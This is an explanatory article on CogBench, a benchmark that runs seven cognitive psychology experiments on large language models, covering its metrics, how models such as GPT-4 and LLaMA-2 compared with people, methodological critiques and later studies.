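# CogBench: measuring how large language models behave in psychology experiments

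## What is CogBench, and how does it measure behavior?

CogBench is a benchmark that tests large language models (LLMs), the neural networks that generate text in chatbots such as ChatGPT, on seven experiments from cognitive psychology. The experiments involve tasks such as judging odds, choosing between slot machines, and pumping up a balloon that may burst. Most LLM benchmarks measure the share of problems a model answers correctly. CogBench instead uses a model's choices to calculate ten numbers that describe how it makes decisions, such as how much risk it takes or how much a single win changes its later choices. People have done the same experiments, so each number can be compared with a human average.

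Julian Coda-Forno, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz, then at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen and at Helmholtz Munich, built CogBench with Jane X. Wang of Google DeepMind. In *CogBench* (2024), they argued that most benchmarks record only how well a model performs. Such benchmarks don't show researchers how the model achieves its results, and they become targets to train for.

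Several unrelated projects are also called CogBench. *CogBench* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether LLMs can detect cognitive impairment from recorded speech. *A Cognitive Evaluation Benchmark of Image Reasoning and Description* (2024) is about describing pictures. The Minnesota NLP group has invited researchers to contribute experiments to its own CogBench. *S1CogBench* (2026) is also a separate benchmark, but it shares some of its 24 tasks with the CogBench described here.

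### Scores and behavior

The balloon game shows why a score can mislead. Each pump adds a point, and a burst balloon loses all its points. Suppose one player never pumps and another pumps every balloon until it bursts. Both finish with zero points, so the score alone can't distinguish the most timid player possible from the most reckless.

Coda-Forno and colleagues call the points a performance metric, which is the score that a participant tries to maximize. The number of pumps is a behavioral metric, which describes how the participant does the task, regardless of the score. Together, all of a model's behavioral metrics make up its cognitive phenotype. The term comes from research on individual differences and mental illness, where a phenotype is a set of mathematically derived parameters that describes one person.

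Researchers were already running psychology experiments on LLMs before CogBench appeared in 2024. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), Binz and Schulz tested a single OpenAI model. They began with 12 short written scenarios, most of them famous, and in all 12 GPT-3 gave either the correct answer or a mistake that people commonly make. Thilo Hagendorff then made the general case for such experiments in *Machine Psychology* (2023), which Binz, Wang and Schulz joined as co-authors only in a later version.

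Binz and Schulz didn't trust this result, because GPT-3's training text probably included the same scenarios. In one puzzle, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the participant must decide which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. GPT-3 picked A and 7, the correct answer, which most people miss. When they listed the same cards as 4, 7, A and K, it picked A and K. So they moved on to experiments that a computer program generates with new numbers each time. Six of CogBench's seven tasks are also generated this way, and two of the seven take their methods directly from Binz and Schulz's study.

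Coda-Forno and colleagues thought the field still lacked breadth. Earlier studies had mostly looked at particular behaviors in isolation, and none had set up a standard procedure for comparing many models on many behaviors.

### The models

In pretraining, an LLM learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a document but has not yet been trained to be an assistant. All later training is called post-training. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata et al., 2026) lists several forms of it, including instruction-tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and training to reason step by step. Another form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people rate highly. One question in the 2024 study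 was whether RLHF also makes a model behave more like a person. The researchers concluded that it does, which is hard to reconcile with the title of the 2026 paper.

The February 2024 preprint covers 35 models. Of these, 24 belong to or derive from LLaMA-2, a family of models from Meta, so the selection is less varied than it might seem. Three are the LLaMA-2 base models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and three are Meta's chat versions. Ten are variants that accept longer texts, and three more, called LongAlpaca, combine this with training on conversations. The rest of the 24 are two Vicuna models, also conversational, and three CodeLlama models, which were trained further on computer code. Another five models come from Falcon and MPT, two other families with downloadable weights.

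Only six of the models are proprietary: GPT-4, text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002 from OpenAI, Claude-1 and Claude-2 from Anthropic, and text-bison from Google. The researchers often had to rely on their best knowledge of these models' size or training data. For example, they put GPT-4 at 1,760 billion parameters, although OpenAI had not published a figure. Across the whole sample, they labeled nine models as trained with RLHF and the two Claude models as trained with a variant in which an AI supplies the feedback.

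In July 2024, Coda-Forno and colleagues presented a version at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that covers 40 models, five more than the preprint. Its abstract is otherwise unchanged, so the added models did not change the main conclusions.

### The procedure

The model receives each experiment as plain text. The prompt contains the instructions, a record of earlier rounds and a question, and it ends partway through an answer, for instance after the word "Machine", for the model to complete. The program then works out the result, adds the choice and its result to the record, and sends the longer prompt back for the next round. The answer is limited to one token (a word or piece of a word), which leaves no room for reasoning. Coda-Forno and colleagues relaxed this limit only when they studied prompts that ask for reasoning.

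CogBench uses no fine-tuning, so a model's weights stay fixed, and it learns about a slot machine only from the record in the prompt. CogBench also sets the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of the next token is, and at zero a model gives the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt. Runs of an experiment still differ because the program draws new payouts or odds for each one.

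To make the results comparable, Coda-Forno and colleagues put every metric on a scale where 0 is an agent that chooses at random and 1 is the average person. If random play earned 40 dollars and people earned 60 on average, a model that earned 55 would score 0.75. (*Centaur*, a 2024 paper about a LLaMA model fine-tuned on human behavior, uses the same scale.) Higher is better on a performance metric, where a model can score well above 1, but not necessarily on a behavioral metric. A score of 2 for risk-taking means the model is twice as far from the random agent as the average person is, and that may be a very bad way to play.

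| Task | Year of the original study | Behavioral metrics | Performance metric | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urn problem | 2020 | Prior weighting, likelihood weighting | Closeness to the correct probability | 100 |
| Horizon task | 2014 | Directed exploration, random exploration | Dollars won | 100 |
| Restless bandit | 2023 | Meta-cognition | Share of choices on the better machine | 10 |
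| Instrumental learning | 2017 | Learning rate, optimism bias | Dollars won | 10 |
| Two-step task | 2011 | Model-basedness | Treasures found | 100 |
| Temporal discounting | 2022 | Temporal discounting | None | 1 |
| Balloon Analogue Risk Task | 2002 | Risk-taking | Points earned | 10 |

### Judging odds: the urn problem

A wheel of fortune has ten equal sections, six labeled F and four labeled J. Urn F holds 8 red balls and 2 blue ones, and urn J holds 2 red and 8 blue. Someone spins the wheel and draws a ball from the urn that matches the winning letter. If the ball is red, how probable is it that it came from urn F?

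Bayes' rule gives the answer. The prior probability of urn F, before the draw, is 0.6. The likelihood of a red ball is 0.8 from urn F and 0.2 from urn J. The chance of getting urn F and then a red ball is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and for urn J it is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The total chance of a red ball is 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56, so the probability that a red ball came from urn F is 0.48 / 0.56 ≈ 0.857.

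The same sum is simpler in odds. The wheel favors F by 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. The red ball favors F by 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. Multiply, and the odds are 6 to 1, which is again 0.857. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition, and then each source of information can have a weight of its own. If p is the participant's answer:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × log(P(F) / P(J)) + β₂ × log(P(ball | F) / P(ball | J))

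Here β₁ is the prior weighting, β₂ is the likelihood weighting, and β₀ is a constant bias towards one urn. Someone who follows Bayes' rule exactly has β₀ = 0 and both weights at 1. Halving the weight on the evidence, to β₂ = 0.5, reduces the ball's odds from 4 to its square root, 2. The total odds become 1.5 × 2 = 3 to 1, and the answer falls from 0.857 to 0.75. Halving the weight on the wheel instead lowers the answer only to 0.83, because the wheel in this example is not very informative.

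Many pairs of weights lead to 0.75, so one answer isn't enough to determine both weights. Coda-Forno and colleagues therefore ran the problem 100 times and fitted the weights by linear regression. In some problems the wheel is close to even and the balls are informative, and in others the reverse is true. People tend to give both sources less than full weight, a habit psychologists call system neglect. The human figures come only from each volunteer's first trial, because the original experiment went on to train its participants and the benchmark measures how a model weighs information by default.

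### Learning from slot machines

Three of the tasks are bandit tasks, in which the participant repeatedly chooses between options and has to learn their payoffs by trying them. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. In every bandit task, the participant has to weigh playing the machine that looks best, which earns money now, against trying another, which may provide information that earns more later.

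In the horizon task, the participant sees four past payouts from two machines and then plays either one more round or six. In one of the prompts, machine J has paid 15 and 11 dollars and machine F has paid 37 and 28. Exploring may help when six rounds remain but not when only one does, so comparing the first free choice in short and long games separates exploration from plain error. Binz and Schulz explain that people explore both by seeking out the machine they know less about (directed exploration) and by letting some noise into their choices (random exploration).

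Both metrics come from a regression of the choice on the difference in past payouts, the length of the game, and the product of the two. The metric for directed exploration is the coefficient on the length of the game, using games in which one machine has three past payouts and the other has one. The metric for random exploration is the coefficient on the product, using games in which each machine has two past payouts, so neither is more informative. This coefficient measures whether past payouts influence the choice less in longer games.

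It is odd to look for random exploration at temperature zero, because that setting removes the model's only source of chance. Any noise must come from the model reacting unevenly to details of the prompt. That noise may look like random exploration in the regression, but it is hardly the strategy that the metric stands for in people.

The restless bandit adds change. One machine pays about 60 dollars on average and the other about 40, and every 18 to 22 rounds they swap. The prompt announces that swaps will happen but not when. After each choice the model must state, from 0 to 1, how confident it is that it picked the better machine. People played 400 rounds of this, models only about 80, because some of them could not take in a longer record. The aim is to measure meta-cognition, which here means how well stated confidence matches the accuracy of the choice:

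QSR = 1 − (accuracy − scaled confidence)²

Accuracy is 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one, and CogBench rescales each model's confidence reports so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. At a scaled confidence of 0.9, a right choice scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores 0.19. A model that is rarely wrong can therefore score well by reporting high confidence nearly every time, without distinguishing its good choices from its bad ones. This makes the metric less independent of performance than one would like.

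In the instrumental learning task the participant visits four casinos, 24 times each and in mixed order. Each casino has two machines, and each machine pays one dollar with a probability of either 0.75 or 0.25. In two of the casinos both machines are equally good. To describe how a model learns here, Coda-Forno and colleagues fit a standard account of learning by trial and error, the Rescorla-Wagner model. It assumes that the participant keeps an estimate V of what each machine is worth and corrects it after every play:

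change in V = α × (payout − V)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, and α is the learning rate. With V at 0.5 and α at 0.2, a win raises the estimate to 0.6. At α = 1, the estimate equals the last payout, and earlier payouts have no effect. The fitting procedure searches for the value of α that makes the LLM's actual choices most probable.

A second fit uses two learning rates, α⁺ for payouts better than expected and α⁻ for payouts worse than expected. The optimism bias is α⁺ − α⁻. If α⁺ is 0.4 and α⁻ is 0.1, the bias is 0.3. A win then raises an estimate from 0.5 to 0.7, while a loss lowers it from 0.5 to only 0.45. People commonly have a positive optimism bias too.

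### Planning: the two-step task

One CogBench task uses a story about space travel. Each day the participant boards a spaceship to planet X or planet Y. The ship reaches that planet 70 percent of the time and otherwise lands on the other one. There the participant trades with one of two aliens and gets either treasure or junk. Each alien's chance of giving treasure changes slowly over the 20 days.

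Suppose the participant boards the ship to X, lands on Y by chance, and gets treasure. A participant that only repeats whatever was last rewarded will board the ship to X again the next day. One that understands how the ships work will switch to the ship to Y, because it is more likely to lead back to the generous alien. Psychologists call the first strategy model-free and the second model-based, where "model" means an internal picture of the task, not a language model.

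Model-basedness is how much a participant's choices depend on such a picture. To measure it, the researchers regress whether the participant stays with the same ship the next day on whether it got treasure, whether the ship went where it was supposed to, and the product of the two. The metric is the coefficient on the product, which is about zero for a purely model-free participant because treasure makes it stay with the ship wherever the ship went. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that the two ways of choosing earn the same number of treasures on average in this design, so in principle you can't tell from the treasure total which one a participant uses.

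### Patience and risk

Temporal discounting is the tendency to value money less the longer one has to wait for it. The task is a questionnaire with choices such as 500 dollars now or 550 in a year. Its three series of questions cover small gains, gains ten times as large, and payments. Each series adapts to the answers to find the point at which the participant stops choosing to wait. Four more questions test for known inconsistencies, such as being impatient about this year but patient about next year. Each series is worth up to 5 points and each of the four extra questions is worth 1, so the score runs from 0, for a participant that always picks the later option, to 19, for one that always picks the sooner. There is no right answer, so the task has no performance metric. Each model takes the test once because the questions never change.

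The examples in the preprint's appendix contain an error. After the model prefers 550 dollars in a year to 500 now, it is offered 600 dollars in a year, which anyone willing to wait for 550 would also take. A search for the point where the model switches to taking the money now should have lowered the delayed amount instead. The error may be only in the printed example, but if the program worked this way, the scores are a less accurate measure of where a model switches than they seem.

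The last task is the balloon game, or Balloon Analogue Risk Task. There are 30 balloons of three types. The risk of bursting on the first pump is 1 in 8 for one type, 1 in 32 for another and 1 in 128 for the third, and it rises with each pump. The participant has to learn from experience which type is which. Because LLMs can favor certain letters, the researchers shuffled the labels A, B and C among the types. But the answers are digits, 1 for stopping and 0 for inflating, and the preprint doesn't mention shuffling these. A model that merely favored one digit would appear extremely cautious or extremely reckless.

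Researchers usually measure people's risk-taking by the average number of pumps on balloons that did not burst. Some LLMs inflate every balloon until it bursts, which leaves nothing to average, so Coda-Forno and colleagues count all attempts to inflate, on every balloon. But a burst ends the count early, so a bold player's count depends partly on how long its balloons happened to last.

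## How did the best-known models behave compared with people?

In their February 2024 preprint, Coda-Forno and colleagues compare people with seven well-known models, including GPT-4, Claude-1, text-davinci-003, text-bison, and LLaMA-2-70 with its chat version. They found that, judged by scores alone, the models did well. GPT-4 and Claude-1 reached human level on five of the six performance metrics, and every model did so on at least three. All seven did well on the urn problem and the instrumental learning task, and all but text-bison beat people on the horizon task. Most had trouble with the restless bandit, though GPT-4 and Claude-1 did not, and the balloon game was too hard for all seven.

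Their behavior was much less human. None of the seven models came close to the average person on most of the behavioral metrics, not even the two with the best scores.

| Behavioral metric | Result for the seven models |
|---|---|
| Prior and likelihood weighting | All gave the prior far more weight than the evidence |
| Directed and random exploration | Little of either in the six that beat people on the horizon task, except that LLaMA-2-70-chat was above human level in random exploration |
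| Meta-cognition | Some, but less than in people, among models that did well on the restless bandit |
| Learning rate | Generally high |
| Optimism bias | Very strong, except in text-bison |
| Model-basedness | At least human level in proprietary models that could do the two-step task, and well above it in GPT-4 |
| Temporal discounting | text-bison and LLaMA-2-70 impatient; text-davinci-003, Claude and LLaMA-2-70-chat patient; GPT-4 close to people |
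| Risk-taking | Either no risks at all or every possible risk |

### Equal scores, opposite behavior

LLaMA-2-70-chat is LLaMA-2-70 after further training to be an assistant. The two had similar scores on all the tasks but behaved differently. In the balloon game, where their scores were the same, one never inflated a balloon and the other never stopped inflating. They also differed in patience, and only the chat model showed much random exploration.

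It is less clear that the balloon result is about risk. A gambler takes risks for the chance of winning more, but a player who never stops inflating can't bank any points. Such a player has probably not understood the game, and Coda-Forno and colleagues saw the extremes as a sign that LLMs struggle to grasp risk. The prompt may have contributed to the problem, because the printed example asks what to do with balloon 5 right after showing that it has burst.

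Temperature zero may also have exaggerated the difference. Suppose one model gives "inflate" a probability of 55 percent at every step and another gives it 45 percent. If the program drew answers at random with those probabilities, the models would average about 1.2 and 0.8 pumps per balloon, ignoring bursts. At temperature zero each model always gives its more probable answer, so the first would pump at every step and the second would never pump. Even a slight preference for one of the two answer digits could therefore determine whether a model always pumps or never does.

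There is some evidence that the game measures risk-taking in people. The researchers who introduced it in 2002 found that results correlated with risk questionnaires and with the risks players reported taking in real life. But *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity of risk preference measures* (2025), which covers 358 measures, found behavioral tasks considerably less stable over time than people's own reports. Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that LLMs' results on their tasks were connected to the models' behavior outside the experiment (external validity).

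### Is a lack of exploration a weakness?

Six of the seven models beat people at the horizon task. Five of those six, all but LLaMA-2-70-chat, explored very little and succeeded mostly by exploitation, which means choosing the machine that has paid best so far. Coda-Forno and colleagues described this as a lack of exploration, but the task may give players little reason to explore.

In *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* (2025), Witte, Thalmann and Schulz gave 236 people three bandit tasks, including this one. (Schulz is also one of CogBench's authors.) With the payouts they used, trying the less familiar machine in a long game never changed which machine looked better. With payouts from an earlier study, it improved the player's judgment in only 9.3 percent of the long games in which one machine was less familiar. CogBench draws its own payouts,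 so the share there may differ. But if exploring adds almost nothing to earnings, a model that never explores will earn almost as much as one that does.

The human baseline is also uncertain. Both of CogBench's exploration metrics are differences between long and short games, and such differences tend to be unreliable. Witte and colleagues tested whether the people who explored most in one session also did so six weeks later. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, directed exploration in the horizon task scored 0.30. The measure that corresponds to CogBench's random exploration scored only about 0.1, and its average across participants fell from 0.74 in the first session to −0.07 in the second.

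An unstable human average is a problem for CogBench, which measures every model against it. If people are only 0.05 above the random agent, a model that is 0.2 above it scores 4. These reliability figures may be lower than they would be for the original task, because Witte and colleagues halved the number of rounds and hid earlier payouts, so their participants had to remember them.

The word "exploration" also suggests a general tendency, and researchers have had trouble finding one in people. Anvari, Billinger and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures*, had 678 people do five exploration tasks, none of them the horizon task, and answer four sets of questions about how much they explore. The 254 who came back a month later behaved fairly consistently within each task, with correlations from 0.44 to 0.69. But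 between tasks, the only statistically significant correlations were 0.17 and 0.23.

Witte and colleagues were more successful. They simplified their models of behavior, used only the long games of the horizon task, and found two tendencies shared by all three of their bandit tasks. One was directed exploration, but the horizon task contributed almost nothing to it. People barely sought out the less familiar machine in the long games. They avoided it less than in the short games, and this difference is enough to produce a positive score on a metric like CogBench's.

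The temperature setting makes the random exploration result even harder to interpret. A model might give the better-looking machine a probability of 95 percent in short games and 60 percent in long ones. That is random exploration by definition, but at temperature zero the model picks the same machine every time, so the metric misses it. *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* (2024) criticizes the use of temperature zero in Binz and Schulz's earlier work on GPT-3. People's answers vary too, and psychologists handle this by collecting many answers.

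### Evidence and optimism

All seven models gave more weight to the wheel than to the ball, yet all scored well on the urn problem. This is possible because ignoring the ball sometimes lowers the score only slightly. Suppose the wheel gives urn F a probability of 0.8, and a red ball favors F by only 0.6 to 0.4. Bayes' rule then gives F a probability of 0.857, so a model that ignores the ball and answers 0.8 loses less than 0.06 points. It would lose much more in problems where the ball is more informative than the wheel, but a mediocre average score may still match people's, since people also make mistakes.

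The prompt describes both the wheel, which sets the prior, and the urns, so the heavy weight on priors shows only that the models made more use of one part of the prompt than of another. Coda-Forno and colleagues took it as a sign of strong biases that are hard to change, which goes too far because the prior in this task is not a belief that the models already held.

De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, nevertheless connected this finding with their own card-sorting test, in which the sorting rule changes without warning. Six open-weight models sorted only 27 to 44 percent of the cards correctly, compared with 70 to 80 percent for people, and they did not improve with more practice on a new rule. The two results may have a common cause, but failing to drop an old rule is a different problem from giving too little weight to a ball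 as evidence.

The high learning rates and strong optimism bias describe a player whose estimates rise sharply after a win and fall slowly after losses. If α⁺ is 0.9 and α⁻ is 0.1, one win raises the estimate for a machine from 0.5 to 0.95, and it takes seven losses in a row to bring it back below 0.5. A model that kept repeating an earlier choice regardless of the reward could produce a similar fit, so the metric doesn't clearly separate optimism from repetition. In two of the four casinos, both machines are equally good, so repeating a choice doesn't reduce the expected reward. This may help explain why models with this pattern still scored well.

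### Planning and confidence

GPT-4 was well above people in model-basedness. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggested that model-basedness and meta-cognition emerge in models that perform well. This is puzzling for the two-step task, because model-free and model-based play earn the same there on average. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, had found equal earnings in simulations of the original task, and then built a variant in which planning earns more. Since planning brings no extra treasure in the two-step task CogBench used, it can't be the reason for a good score. A likelier explanation is that some models were better at using the record in the prompt, which would help them both score well and plan.

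In the restless bandit task, part of the link between performance and meta-cognition comes from how the meta-cognition score is calculated. A model whose scaled confidence is nearly always 0.9 gets a meta-cognition score of about 0.91 if it is right 90 percent of the time, but only about 0.59 if it is right half the time.

GPT-4's lead over people also depends on how well those people understood the two-step task. *Humans are primarily model-based and not model-free learners* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2019) found that participants' choices became mainly model-based when they were given more detailed instructions. It also showed that someone who plans with a mistaken picture of the task can look partly model-free, and that many participants do misunderstand it. So GPT-4 may have been ahead partly because some of the people misunderstood the task.

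The better instructions took the form of a story, according to *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, a plain-language account of the same work. CogBench's prompt also uses a story, but it doesn't mention that a spaceship can land on the wrong planet. A model has to work this out from the record of earlier trips, so GPT-4's result is more impressive if the metric is sound.

That is in some doubt, because Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) showed in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* that small changes in the design can lead a purely model-free player to produce the pattern that CogBench counts as model-based. The CogBench preprint doesn't report a simulation of such a player on its 20-day version, which would show whether this happens there.

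### Patience and familiar questions

The evidence that GPT-4 has human-like patience comes from a single run of 10 to 13 fixed questions. The questions are from a study published in 2022, so some of the models may have had them in their training data. Hagendorff and colleagues criticize many studies of LLMs for reusing published material. They consider program-generated tasks, which make up the rest of CogBench, less vulnerable. New numbers prevent a model from repeating a memorized answer, but it can still use a strategy it has read about, such as Bayes' rule, which textbooks explain with urns and colored balls.

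### What later studies do differently

CogBench's repeated runs change the numbers in a task but not the wording, so they can't show how much a result depends on wording. In tests with *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), a software package for giving psychological tests to LLMs, results varied strongly with the wording and order of the prompts. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that many reported findings about the psychology of LLMs may be artifacts of the method.

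De Langis and colleagues built a testing program, CognitivEval, to address this problem. It combines three versions of the instructions with ten layouts, giving 30 prompts for each task. It records both the model's answer and the probability the model assigns to the correct one, which can reveal differences that accuracy alone doesn't. Qwen2-7B, for instance, was equally accurate at reversing lists of 15, 20 and 30 digits, but it gave the correct answers lower probabilities on the longest lists. Similar data from the balloon game would show whether the two LLaMA models were far apart or just on either side of 50 percent. The method needs access to a model's internal probabilities, so de Langis and colleagues excluded proprietary models such as GPT-4o from their experiments.

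They also argue that one experiment is weak evidence about any mental ability, and that researchers should look for agreement between tasks. CogBench can't show such agreement because each of its ten metrics comes from only one task.

Yax and Palminteri (2026), in *The Motivation and Methods for Machine Psychology*, also raise the problem of turning a task into text. They call the way LLMs take in and interact with their surroundings an "umwelt", a term for the world as a particular creature perceives it, and argue that it limits which tasks are meaningful for a model. In the balloon game, for example, a person watches a balloon swell on a screen, while a model gets a few lines about points and explosions.

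*CogGym*, the largest of the newer projects, also has Schulz among its many authors. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 models on 258 experiments, running every question ten times. They describe each experiment in a single file, which the software turns into a web page for people and a prompt for models, so that people and models get closely matched instructions. They count CogBench among earlier efforts that converted experiments by hand, and warn that such efforts often don't check systematically whether the prompt matches the original.

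CogGym measures how well a model's average answers match people's. On text experiments, the best model accounted for 59 percent of the variation in human answers. Wu and colleagues estimated how high a score could reasonably go by comparing one half of the human participants with the other half, which gave 93 percent. They also repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new people. The new people's answers matched the original human data better than answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did (84 percent against 62), so poor human data or faulty conversion of the experiments probably doesn't explain the gap between models and people.

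Wu and colleagues also ran two checks that are relevant to CogBench's weak points. Models gave nearly the same answer each time even when the temperature was above zero, so raising it might not be enough to produce as much variety as people show. To look for contamination, they asked models to name the paper that an experiment came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 29 of 175 titles exactly right. It matched people slightly better on experiments whose titles it recalled better, but the relationship was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, though a model could remember a study's questions without remembering its title.

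However, CogGym can't replace CogBench, because it can't yet run experiments in which each step depends on the participant's earlier answers. This rules out six of CogBench's seven tasks, leaving only the urn problem.

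## What difference did size, training data, open release and prompting make?

Coda-Forno and colleagues used differences among the preprint's 35 models to study what affects a model's behavior. For each model, they recorded the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the length of text it could take in, and whether its weights could be downloaded. They also recorded whether its training had included RLHF, conversations or extra computer code. They concluded that larger models scored higher and were more model-based, that training data and code made no clear difference, and that downloadable models took fewer risks than proprietary ones.

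### How the regression works

Regression estimates how much a metric changes with one feature while the others stay the same. An ordinary regression treats every model as independent evidence, but most of the models here derive from LLaMA-2. If LLaMA-2-7 takes few risks, the nine models derived from it probably will too, so counting all ten separately would exaggerate the evidence.

Coda-Forno and colleagues therefore used a multilevel regression, which gives each group of related models its own baseline:

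metric = group baseline + β₁ × size + β₂ × training data + … + error

Each β is the estimated effect of one feature. LLaMA-2-70 and its chat version share a baseline, so a consistent difference between them must come from something the extra training changed.

This design suits questions about fine-tuning, but it doesn't help much with size or open release. Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, and every model in the sample that derives from a downloadable base is also downloadable. The preprint's description suggests that each base model forms a group with its descendants. If so, the 35 models fall into only 12 groups, one for each of the six proprietary models, Falcon, MPT and the four sizes of LLaMA-2. The estimates for size and open release then depend on comparing these 12 groups.

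### Larger models

Models with more parameters tended to have higher average performance scores (β = 0.277, z = 14.1) and higher model-basedness (β = 0.481, z = 4.2). Here z is β divided by its standard error, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if z is above about 2 or below about −2.

The preprint gives the first coefficient as 0.277 ± 0.39, but the 0.39 is almost certainly a misprint for 0.039. The printed range includes zero, which is impossible with a z of 14.1. In the other regressions the range is 1.96 standard errors on each side, and the same calculation here gives 1.96 × 0.277 / 14.1 ≈ 0.039.

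Even so, 14.1 is surprisingly high for 35 models. This may be because of what counted as one observation, which the preprint doesn't specify. Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues (2026), in *NeuReasoner*, reran CogBench on newer models and described how its scoring program works. The program combines all runs of the urn problem, the horizon task and the two-step task into one score per model, but scores each run of the other three generated tasks separately. If the 2024 regressions used these scores directly, they had one observation per model for model-basedness and ten for risk-taking. Consistent with this, model-basedness has the smallest of the four z values the preprint reports. Ten runs of the same model provide little more evidence about the effect of size than one run, and treating them as independent could inflate z by a factor of up to √10, or about 3.2.

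The sizes of the proprietary models are uncertain. The researchers estimated GPT-4 at 1,760 billion parameters, text-bison at 340 billion, Claude-2 at 200 billion, Claude-1 at 100 billion and the two davinci models at 170 billion each.

GPT-4 is so much larger than the other models that it may determine the result. The preprint doesn't mention taking logarithms, and if the regression used raw parameter counts, GPT-4 alone accounts for about 92 percent of the variance in size. If β is the change in score per standard deviation of size (about 293 billion parameters), going from 7 to 70 billion parameters would raise the predicted score by only 0.06, while going from 70 billion to GPT-4's size would raise it by 1.6. The regression would mostly compare GPT-4 with the other models, and GPT-4 differed from them in much more than size.

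Other researchers have also found that larger models do better on cognitive tests. In *Cognitive Assessment of Language Models* (2024), McDuff and colleagues found that parameter count predicted scores for reasoning, memory and executive functioning. In *MotiveBench* (2025), a test of reasoning about people's motives, average accuracy was 57 percent for models under 10 billion parameters, 62 percent for medium-sized ones and 71 percent for those above 34 billion.

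A fairer test compares a large and a small model of the same generation from the same company. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) did this with four model families, mostly from 2023 and 2024, using questions psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. On questions about beliefs, which have a correct answer, larger models were more rational. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash got five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two.

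On questions about preferences, larger models instead gave more of the answers that most people give, even when those answers violate the standard economic theory of rational choice. Claude 3 Opus did so on four of six questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku on three, and the older Claude 2 on one. A larger model may therefore behave less like people on one task and more like them on another, which an average over all tasks would hide.

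Javadov and colleagues ran the closest later test of the CogBench results, using three sizes of Qwen3, a family of downloadable models from Alibaba. Qwen3 can answer directly or, in its "thinking" mode, write out a long chain of reasoning first. Because both modes use the same weights, comparing them shows the effect of reasoning.

| CogBench result (random = 0, human = 1) | Thinking | 8 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
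|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six performance scores | Off | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| | On | 1.07 | 1.16 | 0.75 |
| Urn problem score | Off | 0.49 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| | On | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Model-basedness | Off | 0.84 | 2.20 | 3.05 |
| | On | 5.38 | 6.13 | 6.77 |
| Balloon game score | Off | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| | On | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Risk-taking | Off | 1.29 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| | On | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.15 |

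The averages in the table leave out temporal discounting, which Javadov and colleagues count as a performance score although it has no right answer.

Model-basedness rose with size whether thinking was on or off, as it had in 2024. Average performance did not rise steadily with size. With thinking off, the smallest model was barely better than random, but the largest did slightly worse than the middle one. With thinking on, the largest had the lowest average of the three. Much of this low average came from the horizon task, where its score fell from 1.97 with thinking off to −0.36, worse than random play.

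Three models are too few to overturn a trend, and their fourfold range of sizes is narrow compared with the 2024 sample. Many of these scores also come from few runs, and the two-step result is a single coefficient per model and mode, with no error estimate. But the 2024 result doesn't mean that a somewhat larger model will do better on these tasks.

### Training data and code

Neither the amount of training data nor training on code had a clear effect on performance or model-basedness. Coda-Forno and colleagues suggested that data quality may matter more than quantity, and that larger models also tend to get more data, which makes it hard to separate the effects of model size and amount of data.

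Their second explanation doesn't fit their own figures very well. They listed GPT-4 with 1.56 trillion tokens of training data, less than the 2 trillion for even the smallest LLaMA-2 model. If GPT-4 really had much more data, the regression may have attributed some of the effect of data to size. Also, 19 of the 35 models are listed with exactly 2 trillion tokens, which leaves little variation for estimating the effect of data.

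The result on code depends on three CodeLlama models. Two can each be compared with the LLaMA-2 model they came from, but the third, with 34 billion parameters, has no LLaMA-2 counterpart in the sample. According to the preprint's list, CodeLlama models were also trained on half a trillion more tokens than LLaMA-2 and could take in four times as much text at once. Any effect of code therefore can't be separated from the effects of those changes.

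The label "code" also applies only to models fine-tuned on code. GPT-4 is labeled as a model without code, although it could write programs and must have seen many in training. The comparison therefore can't show whether code in a model's original training data improves its decisions. The abstract concludes only that fine-tuning on code "does not necessarily enhance" behavior, and results from three models can't support a much stronger claim.

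### Open release and risk

Open-source models took fewer risks than proprietary ones in the balloon game (β = −0.612, z = −11.4). Even if repeated runs inflated that z value by the full factor of 3.2, the corrected value would still be about −3.6. Coda-Forno and colleagues had expected proprietary models to be more cautious, because companies often add hidden instructions to a user's prompt and the researchers thought these might steer a model towards safer choices.

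The larger problem is that open release can't be separated from size in this sample. Every proprietary model has at least 100 billion parameters by the researchers' estimates, and every open-source model has 70 billion or fewer. The preprint describes the difference as holding with all else equal, but the regression can adjust for size only if we assume that the effect of size continues in the same way across that gap. Five of the six proprietary models were also trained with RLHF or its AI-feedback variant, compared with six of the 29 open-source models.

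Six models is a small group, especially for the risk metric. The best-known models were all at one extreme or the other, so the group's average would have moved a long way if a single proprietary model had switched extremes. A slight preference for one answer digit could be enough to cause such a switch.

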